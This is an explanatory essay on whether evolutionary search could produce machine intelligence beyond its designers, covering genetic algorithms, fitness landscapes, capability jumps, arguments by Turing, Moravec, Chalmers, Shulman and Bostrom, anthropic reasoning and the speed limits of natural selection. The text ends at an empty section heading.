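# Evolutionary Search as a Route to Machine Intelligence Beyond Its Designers

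## How evolutionary search works and what counts as a jump

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that improve a design by repeated variation and selection. A program generates many candidate designs, scores each one, keeps mostly the better ones, changes those at random and repeats the process. The candidates may be programs, electronic circuits, neural networks or anything else that a computer can represent and test. Unlike ordinary engineering, the method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what a good design looks like inside, only to recognise good behaviour. It also differs from gradient descent, the method used to train today's AI systems, which calculates how to change each parameter to lower the error.

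Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, reports that many AI researchers had come to think the rules underlying intelligence were too complex to write by hand, and she counts evolutionary methods among the alternatives. If people can test for intelligence without being able to design it, an evolutionary search might produce a system more intelligent than they are. How seriously to take this possibility depends on whether the designers can understand the product, why the search is usually slow, and whether a slow search that accumulates accidental improvements can end in a capability jump, a gain far above what the system's earlier trend would have predicted. The answers depend a good deal on how the search works, which is simple enough to work through with pencil and paper.

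### The loop of a genetic algorithm

The best-known form of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland and his students developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. It encodes each candidate solution as a string of symbols, usually ones and zeros. Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995) describes a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits encode a route. Routes that bring the robot closer to the exit score higher.

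The program then runs through these steps:

1. It generates a population of random strings.
2. It scores every string with the fitness function, the rule that says how good a candidate is. Scoring one candidate once is one evaluation.
3. It selects two parents. A string with a higher score has a higher chance of selection, and the same string can become a parent more than once.
4. With some fixed probability it crosses the parents over: it cuts both at the same random point and swaps the tails, which gives two offspring. Otherwise the offspring are plain copies.
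5. It mutates the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability, 0.001 for instance.
6. When there are as many offspring as there were strings to begin with, they replace the old population, and the program returns to step 2.

One pass through the loop is a generation. A run, according to Mitchell, typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more.

### One generation by hand

Mitchell works through a generation with four strings of eight bits, where the score is simply the number of ones. This is her starting population, with each string's share of the total score of 12 added:

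| String | Bits | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 2 in 12 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 6 in 12 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 1 in 12 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 3 in 12 |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score. On average, four spins pick B twice, D once, and A and C less than once each. In the example, the spins pick B and D as one pair and B and C as another. By chance, A is not picked, although it scores higher than C.

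B and D cross over after the first bit. The first bit of B joins the last seven of D to make 10110100, and the first bit of D joins the last seven of B to make 01101110. B and C do not cross over, so their offspring are copies. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of 10110100 and the first bit of the copy of B, in both cases from 1 to 0. The new population is 10110000 (score 3), 01101110 (score 5), 00100000 (score 1) and a second 01101110 (score 5).

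The average score has risen from 3 to 3.5, but the best string, which scored 6, is gone. Many versions of the algorithm prevent this by copying the best string unchanged into the next generation. The example includes mutations for illustration. With 32 bits in the population and a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, a real run would produce one about every 31 generations.

Half of the new population consists of the same string, so it has less variety to recombine than the original population had. All four original strings also end in a zero, as do all four new ones, so crossover cannot put a one in the last place. Only a mutation can, and with a 0.001 chance in each of the four strings, the average wait is about 250 generations. In a population of a hundred random strings, every position would almost certainly have a one in at least one string from the start.

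Large populations require many evaluations, as Whitley (1994) points out in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*. A population of 200 strings run for 50 generations needs 10,000 evaluations. If each one takes an hour, as a long simulation might, the run takes more than a year. Trying every string is also impractical unless the strings are short. Eight bits allow only 256 strings, but 30 bits allow about a billion and 400 bits allow 2^400, which Whitley compares to the search space of chess. He classes genetic algorithms among the "weak methods" of AI, which assume little about the problem and so apply to almost any problem. Where a good specialised method exists, it may well do better.

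### Landscapes, traps and flat ground

Researchers picture all this as movement over a fitness landscape, the set of all possible candidates with their scores, where a small variation leads to a neighbouring candidate. In the example the landscape has 256 points, and each string has eight neighbours, one for each bit that a mutation might flip. (The picture is a simplification of living nature. As Mitchell points out, an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, so the landscape changes as the population does.)

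Counting ones gives nearly the easiest landscape to search. Every string except 11111111 has at least one neighbour with a higher score, so a search that accepts only improvements will reach the top. Improvements become harder to find as the score rises. String B, with six ones, has two better neighbours and six worse ones, while a string with seven ones has only one better neighbour. Specialists call this problem OneMax, and *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) records its nickname, the "drosophila of EC" (evolutionary computation), after the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories.

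Small changes to the scoring rule are enough to spoil the friendliness. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), a paper on language models that prove theorems about evolutionary algorithms, defines a version with a gap just below the best string. Antipov and Doerr (2018), in *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus*, define another in which the gap is flat. For eight bits and a gap of width three, the rules give these scores:

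| Number of ones | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Count with a gap | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Count with flat ground | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The string 01101110 from the new population has five ones and scores 8 under the rule with a gap. Changing any 1 to 0 lowers the score to 7, and changing any 0 to 1 lowers it to 2. The string is a local optimum, a candidate that no small variation improves, although a better one exists further away. The score rises only if all three zeros flip at once and no other bit does. If each bit flips with probability 1/8, this happens in about one offspring in a thousand. The rule is probably harsher than most practical problems. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021) objects that, although real problems may have local optima, a search can usually leave them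 without finding one perfect combination of changes.

In the flat region, flipping the fourth bit of 01101110 gives 01111110, which still scores 5. This is a neutral mutation, a change that leaves the score the same. Under the plain count a single flip is never neutral, because it always adds or removes a one. A search that accepts offspring with an equal score can drift across the flat region by neutral mutations, while one that accepts only higher scores can never cross it by single flips. But Antipov and Doerr note that the algorithm learns little from each evaluation there and performs "an unguided random walk". Most flips also lead away from the all-ones string, because a string with six ones, for example, has six ones to lose and only two zeros to fill. With one random flip per evaluation, going from five ones to eight takes about 15 evaluations on average under the plain count and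 about 107 across the flat region.

The best score behaves in much the same way in both of the spoiled landscapes. It reaches a plateau, a long stretch of a run in which it does not rise. (Antipov and Doerr use "plateau" for the flat region itself.) An observer cannot tell from the score alone whether the population is stuck in a trap or drifting over neutral ground towards something better. How long such waits last for longer strings depends partly on luck, but it can also be analysed mathematically.

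### Three things that can jump

At the end of the wait, the best score goes from 5 to 8 in a single evaluation. This is a jump in one sense, a sudden rise in the best score within one run. It is evidence about the scoring rule and the landscape, but about little else. Researchers often publish averages over many runs, because runs with different random numbers differ in their details, and averaging can hide the jump. If a hundred runs each jump at a different moment, their average rises smoothly.

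A claim about a capability jump is about a system's measured performance relative to the trend of earlier systems. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expresses such jumps in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200 extra units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but arrived in five, so the invention came 95 years early. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one.

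It then searched 38 historical trends, picked because they looked likely to contain such breaks, and found at least one break of ten years or more in 20 of them. Only ten events produced a break of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Because of how it chose the cases, the group treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no break of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018.

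Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts could not establish a clear advance in cost-effectiveness. Evolutionary search poses a further problem because the rate of progress during a plateau is zero, and at that rate any gain equals infinitely many years of progress. The trend used for comparison must therefore include the climb before the plateau, or every small step after a plateau will count as a large jump.

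*Takeoff*, a chapter from a textbook on AI safety, distinguishes the speed of overall AI progress from its continuity. Speed is how fast AI systems become dramatically more powerful. Continuity is whether the gains follow a pattern that people could have extrapolated. Growth can therefore be very fast and still continuous, or slow with sudden breaks.

A jump at one of these levels does not imply a jump at the next. A run may improve sharply overnight and still produce a system no better than the trend predicted, and a system may beat the trend on one test while the field as a whole progresses as before. Anyone who uses evolutionary runs to predict the future of AI therefore has to justify both steps, from run to system and from system to field.

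### Steady progress across a threshold

A capability can also rise steadily and become useful rather suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth) gives the example of boats: they may improve a little every year, but at some point one of them can reach the next island. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, supply the arithmetic for tasks with many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it completes half the time then has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Let the accuracy per step rise by one percentage point at a time:

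| Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 96% | 1.7% | about 17 |
| 97% | 4.8% | about 23 |
| 98% | 13% | about 34 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |

A firm that needs one success in three attempts can use the system at 99% but not at 98%, even though that increase was no bigger than the others. Someone who tracked the first column could have predicted when the system would become useful to the firm, so this was not a capability jump by the definition above. It would still have surprised anyone who tracked only completed 100-step tasks and drew a straight line through the early results.

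The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant through a task and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments depart from them. The language models they tested became less accurate as a task went on, partly because their earlier errors remained in the text they were working from. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect of earlier errors.

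AI Impacts doubts that thresholds of this kind often produce sudden gains in value. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the better gun would also cost far more, and value for money would not jump. The group offers this as a theoretical argument and does not claim to know how well the record supports it. The argument assumes that people can see the threshold and judge what it would cost to reach. In an evolutionary run where neighbouring strings have equal scores, they cannot judge this from the score, since a string with seven ones, a single flip from the top, scores the same as a string with five.

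## The case that evolution shows a route to machine intelligence

The idea of breeding an intelligent machine is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, also considered how to produce a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. Alan Turing guessed that this would take at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write the whole program if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a faster method.

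### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. Researchers could not expect to get it right at the first attempt, so they would have to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another to see whether it did better or worse. Turing himself compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

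Turing gave two reasons to expect faster progress than in nature. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it faster. The experimenter also doesn't have to rely on random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. Only the second reason depends on understanding the machine. If the machine becomes too complicated to understand, the experimenter can still test different versions and keep the better ones.

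Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He was writing about education, but the point applies equally to a machine whose structure came from mutation and a long series of trials.

Turing also recommended some randomness in the search, and his example shows that this advice depends on how common solutions are. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by counting up from 51 or by picking numbers at random. The only such number is 81, which counting finds on the 31st attempt, while random picks would take about 150 attempts on average. He preferred the random method for learning machines because he thought there were probably a great many satisfactory solutions, and a systematic search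 might have to work through an enormous block that contained none. The main dispute in the later debate is whether workable designs for intelligence are that common.

Turing had little evidence of his own. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, which is weaker than claiming that machines would overtake people.

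### From birds to aeroplanes

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, argued that if evolution has produced a device, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult for our technology.

His reason is that evolution and engineering face the same obstacle. The number of ways to assemble a set of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so neither can try them all. A design with 20 parts and ten options for each part has 10^20 possible versions. But anyone who can perfect four subassemblies of five parts separately needs at most 400,000 trials, plus some planning to make them fit together. Evolution worked in stages like these, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals, and engineers can too. Working in stages only reduces the number of trials if a subassembly can be evaluated before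 the rest of the design exists. It doesn't help where three changes have to happen together before the score rises at all, as in the landscape with a gap just below the best string.

Moravec compared machine intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, and within a few decades of the first successes, aircraft far surpassed them. The comparison suggests that engineers can go beyond a natural model. It's a weaker guide to timing, because people may lack the ideas to build something even when nature shows that it can exist. Moravec thought that the computers of his day were 100,000 to a million times too slow, that the gap could close in ten years, and that machines might reach human equivalence by the next decade. A reader of a related Moravec paper had already objected, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*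 (1976), that existing ideas in AI might not produce human-level intelligence even with a thousand times more computing power than Moravec considered necessary.

### Two arguments from the same fact

The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). Evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can probably produce it too "before long", by which he means within centuries. They therefore probably will, unless a disaster, a decision not to try or some other obstacle prevents it. He thinks people can probably match evolution because it works without foresight, and beings who have foresight should be able to get the same result much faster.

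Chalmers recognises several ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have needed a history too complex for anyone ever to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore also offers a version that starts from the premise that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks intelligence evolved mainly through luck must then reject that premise.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found that people were using this fact about evolution in two different arguments. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the premises roughly as follows:

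| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
| Premise 2 | If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same |
| Premise 3 | If it is non-hard for evolution, human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be able to run genetic algorithms with as much optimising power as natural selection applied in our past. |
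| Premise 4 | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably produce it before too long. | None |
| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | Genetic algorithms will before long produce some results comparable to evolution's, including human-level intelligence. |

The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution as evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence, and leaves engineers free to use any method. Its particular challenge is to justify the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs evidence from outside evolutionary history. But if we are confident that engineers can solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind search, the argument is pointless, because it no longer matters whether intelligence was one of those problems.

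The argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't require engineers to have any insight into intelligence, but it does require a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simply repeating evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of hardware progress at the historical rate, so the argument depends on large reductions in the computing power required, and nobody knows how to estimate those. Both arguments also depend on premise 2, and our existence is poor evidence for it.

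### Past the designer

Even if both arguments succeed, they only establish that machines could reach human-level intelligence. The case for going further starts from the fact that selection doesn't require anyone to understand what it produces. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who commented on Chalmers's paper, objected that people would need to understand their own minds completely before they could design a greater one. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, in which case this self-knowledge isn't necessary.

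However, an evolutionary search can select for brilliant answers only if its fitness function scores them higher than merely good ones. This is less difficult where answers are hard to find but easy to check, or where candidates can compete directly. Chess programs, for example, can keep improving by playing one another even when no human can beat them. It is much harder to imagine a fitness function that works above the human level for abilities such as political judgement.

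Chalmers also argues that artificial evolution seems to be an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Researchers who had evolved a human-level system could probably improve the algorithm, run it for longer and get a more intelligent one. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time but isn't obviously extendible, since better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent.

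This is partly a claim about the fitness landscape just above the human level. If human-level systems sit on a local optimum, running evolution for longer may not make them more intelligent. Chalmers mentions this possibility, along with the possibility that people are already as intelligent as any system can be, but he finds neither very plausible. In his reply, he argues that the space of possible computations is vast and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. The biological record provides no test of the claim, since no species on Earth has evolved beyond human intelligence.

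Other commentators were less confident. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the first commentaries, reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that artificial evolution is not extendible, and that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he never needed an unlimited method, because a small extension is enough to go beyond human-level intelligence, and after that he relies on a different premise.

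### The proportionality thesis

That premise concerns machines that design machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent successor. The argument depends on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every system can produce a successor that is at least a fixed percentage more intelligent, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence that physics permits.

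He names three ways in which the thesis may fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence. Returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Or greater intelligence may not reliably make a system a better designer.

Diminishing returns make an enormous difference. With a steady gain of 10% per generation, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, on whatever scale makes such a statement meaningful. With gains that halve each time, the series never gets more than about 21% above it. (The scale itself is open to question. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one, so the measure has to fit our ordinary judgements reasonably well.)

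A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, this "superteacher" could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the comparison is worth taking seriously. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may set a limit. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to show that designing AI is different. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the thesis, since he thinks the success of his argument may largely depend on it.

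The case for evolutionary search depends only partly on this thesis. A long enough run might produce a system more intelligent than its designers even if that system had no talent for design, because the algorithm would still supply the variations. The thesis matters when the evolved systems take over the work of improvement, which experimenters now study on a small scale with self-modifying agents.

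### Why our own existence proves so little

The main objection is to premise 2, that producing human intelligence was non-hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

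Whether evolution produces intelligent life often or rarely, people who look back on their own history will find that it produced their ancestors, because nobody is around to make the observation on the planets where it failed. This bias in the evidence is called a selection effect. Similarly, a lottery winner who knew nothing about the other tickets couldn't infer from winning that the odds were good.

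Philosophers disagree about how we should reason about being one observer among others, and whether our existence is evidence of anything depends on the answer. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, discover that your room is one of the first ten, and have to judge how the coin landed.

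According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers of your kind who actually exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is, so your room number is evidence for heads. Supporters of the Self-Indication Assumption add that your existence itself favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. On this view, you should lean heavily towards tails before you look at your room number, because a hundred times as many people exist if the coin landed tails.

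| | Before you see the room number | After you see that it is in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| With the Self-Indication Assumption | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

The Self-Sampling Assumption alone supports the objection when applied to evolution. If "observers of your kind" means evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where evolution produced intelligence, whether that was easy or nearly impossible. Our existence is then no reason to prefer Non-hard Intelligence.

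The Self-Indication Assumption reverses the result. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so someone who began undecided should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence. Hardly any evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a supporter of the assumption should still be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Non-hard Intelligence is true.

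This doesn't mean that intelligence must be as easy as possible to evolve. If it usually evolved quickly, few observers would find that it took 4.5 billion years on their planet, as it did on ours. The apparent absence of aliens also needs an explanation, though the assumption favours explanations in which intelligence is common but something else, such as the impossibility of travel between stars, keeps it out of sight. Given such complications, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude harder to evolve than one success per solar system would imply, but nowhere near as hard as in Hard Intelligence.

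Many readers will feel that the assumption lets us conclude too much about biology without any biological evidence. It has other strange consequences too. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must, after applying the assumption, be certain that the world is like that. Chalmers is still fairly sympathetic to it. Those who aren't have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

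### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Such evidence exists, because the selection effect guarantees only what observers need in order to exist. Our ancestors did not need echolocation, for example. Suppose you are evenly divided between thinking that it evolves on 1% of planets like ours and thinking that it evolves on all of them. Learning about bats should then make you consider the second view 100 times as likely as the first, even under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals outside our line of descent.

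Moravec had already collected such cases, including a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. After many failed attempts and retreats to its lair, the octopus comes out, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. He also reports that Indian elephants that wear bells stuff them with mud before raiding a plantation for bananas. Shulman and Bostrom add a crow called Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

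Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and the one with elephants about 100 million years ago. Complex learning, memory and tool use therefore evolved more than once from very simple beginnings. If evolving these abilities had required a one-in-10^1000 accident, we would expect to find them only among our own ancestors.

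In the slides of a talk on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from the wormlike ancestor. The difficult step may be from the intelligence of crows, octopuses or chimpanzees to that of humans. Or the ancestor's brain may have had a rare architecture that was unusually easy to extend, which all its descendants inherited.

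Inherited luck is the hardest possibility to exclude. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they may have been arbitrarily unlikely. Traits that evolved separately can also depend on a shared inheritance. Eyes evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. We also don't know that an octopus brain works in a way that evolution could have built up to the human level. It may be like a chess program, which beats people at chess but uses methods that nobody can easily adapt to other tasks.

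The absence of a second human-level species on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that the final step to human-level intelligence is difficult. People have driven many species to extinction, including all the other hominids, and they occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second from evolving, nearly all such species will be alone on their planets, however easy the step was.

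### What the timing shows

The timing of evolution on Earth is a different kind of evidence, and its first implication is unfavourable to this case. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve is within a factor of two or so of the total time Earth can support life. There's no obvious reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it typically needed far less, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically needs far longer than a planet has, and that we are among the rare early successes.

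The same timetable limits how many improbable steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson uses an example to explain why. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks have expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as they normally would, but the three hard ones take roughly equal times, say 15 to 20 minutes each. Even if one of the hard locks normally took a million years, it would take about as long as the other two in a successful attempt, because slower attempts would run out of time.

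When a planet completes every hard step in time, the time left over also tends to be about as long as one hard step took. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. Dividing the total of 5.6 billion years by the remainder gives about five hard steps. This estimate is rough, but much larger numbers fit Earth's timing badly. Hanson calculates that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that succeed would do so as early as Earth did. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is proportional to t^n, so the share falls to about 1% with twenty steps and to a few in ten billion with a hundred.

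Evolution therefore can have needed extraordinary luck at only a few hard steps, and ordinary selection must have been enough between them. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This result is encouraging if the difficult part of AI is whatever distinguishes people from apes.

But the timing is almost no evidence of how hard each step was, just as the time taken to open a lock barely distinguishes a million-year lock from a ten-hour one. Seven steps with a chance of one in 10^143 each would be enough to produce Hard Intelligence. The model also assumes that the steps come in a fixed order and that each has a constant chance of happening, so it doesn't account for quick dead ends. If the first kind of nervous system to evolve usually filled every niche and could never develop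 very far, most planets would get stuck, but the timetable on the successful ones would look the same. Engineers could abandon such a design and start again more easily than evolution could.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports premise 2, while the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. The argument is best supported for the period from early nervous systems to complex animal brains, which matters most if the problems that AI designers face arose after nervous systems did. Evolution could still have been extremely difficult before nervous systems arose, and there could have been a single very hard step afterward.

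Chalmers still considers the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but because of the worries about complexity and the selection effect, he now gives it a secondary role, behind the argument that people will be able to emulate a brain. Premise 2 matters more for evolutionary search than for AI in general. If it is false, engineers might still find another way to build AI, but anyone repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to be reasonably sure of one success.

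## The case that evolutionary search is too slow

Even when evolution produces intelligence, it may do so too slowly for the method to be worth copying. Chalmers treated evolution's lack of foresight as a reason to expect faster progress from engineers, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, thinks it means they shouldn't take design ideas from evolution at all. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), he argues that natural selection is simple enough for biologists to calculate how inefficient it is. He accepts that it explains the living world, but thinks people who admire the results overrate the process.

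### How a useful mutation spreads

If individuals with a certain mutation leave 1.03 times as many offspring as individuals without it, the mutation's advantage, s, is 0.03, which is large for a single mutation. Most mutations with this advantage still disappear, because each one starts in a single individual. In a population of constant size, an ordinary individual leaves one offspring on average, and the first individual with the mutation leaves 1.03. With random variation around that average, it leaves none about 36% of the time, and any offspring it leaves face the same risk.

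Let P be the chance that the mutation survives this dangerous period and spreads. The mutation dies out only if the lines of all the first bearer's offspring die out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the simplest kind of random variation, then 1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P). When s is small, P is close to 2s, a result the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. A 3% advantage therefore gives a mutation about a 6% chance of spreading. Population size doesn't matter, because a mutation with a hundred or so bearers is already fairly safe.

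Spreading then takes a long time. The ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. In a population of N, it must rise from about 1 to N to about N to 1, a factor of N², which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For N = 100,000 and s = 0.03, that is 768 generations. Because the time depends on the logarithm of N, a population five times as large needs only 875. With an advantage of 1% in a population of a million, spreading takes 2,763 generations.

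A mutation that dies out may occur again. Yudkowsky estimates that this takes about a hundred generations in a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters. If the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading through the population each time it occurs, it must occur about 17 times on average before it succeeds. That takes 1,700 generations, and spreading takes another 900.

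Many mutations can spread at once, so these times don't simply add up over the whole genome. In *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, the geneticist Kimura calculates how many genes can evolve together, given the share of its reproduction that a species can spare for selection. If the share is 10%, which he considers reasonable for large mammals, the number is just over 5% of the breeding population, or about 500 genes in a population of 10,000. A species may therefore complete an improvement every few generations, even though each takes hundreds of generations to spread.

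### What natural selection has to do without

The delays do add up when improvements depend on one another. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have gene A. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and a new copy of B has a 0.1% chance of spreading. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10%. So A has to spread because of some benefit of its own before B can follow. Every intermediate step must be useful when it occurs, because natural selection cannot preserve a useless part until a later one makes it useful.

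Bacteria exchange genes across species, but animals rarely do, so solutions also seldom transfer between animal species. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes get no benefit from it. Even within a species, a gene spreads only through its bearers' descendants. Yudkowsky compares this to Henry Ford having to sell each car to buy the parts for 1.01 more cars, without investors or imitators, until he has made a million.

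A programmer has none of these handicaps and, according to Yudkowsky, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, learn from a single failed test, focus on the part that caused the failure, and post the code online for others to copy. By contrast, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times, as far as biologists know.

The comparison shows that people are much faster at problems they know how to solve. It is less persuasive for problems they don't know how to solve, and the case for evolutionary search assumes that intelligence may be one of them. Yudkowsky himself says that he can't fully explain how a programmer does it, and that nobody can yet build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

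### One bit per generation

Yudkowsky argues in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) that selection can add only a limited amount of information in a generation and can preserve only a limited amount. This is his answer to the objection that the 3.85 billion years life has had to evolve could compensate for a lot of inefficiency.

The argument measures selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. If two parents have 16 offspring and two survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight, which is three bits. If they have four offspring and two survive, that is one bit. Yudkowsky considers one bit roughly right for mammals, because some have more offspring but many deaths are due to chance.

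Robert Worden derived the limit on the rate in 1995 and restated it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). Under this limit, if each pair has n offspring on average, a species can gain no more than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run. Worden counts only information that shows in observable traits. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection continues until all have blue, the species has gained one bit. The limit applies to the whole species, so the brain, the immune system and everything else must share it.

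The reason for such a limit is easiest to see in a population that reproduces by copying. Suppose that one individual in 1,024 has the best genome, and that half the population dies in each generation but nobody with that genome does. The genome's share of the population then doubles each generation, so it takes over in ten generations. Selecting one genome out of 1,024 provides ten bits of information, or one bit per generation. A weaker advantage makes the takeover slower, but Haldane found that the total number of deaths stays the same. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports that Kimura identified this total as exactly the information gained. It adds that the relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when there is recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents.

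### MacKay's faster model

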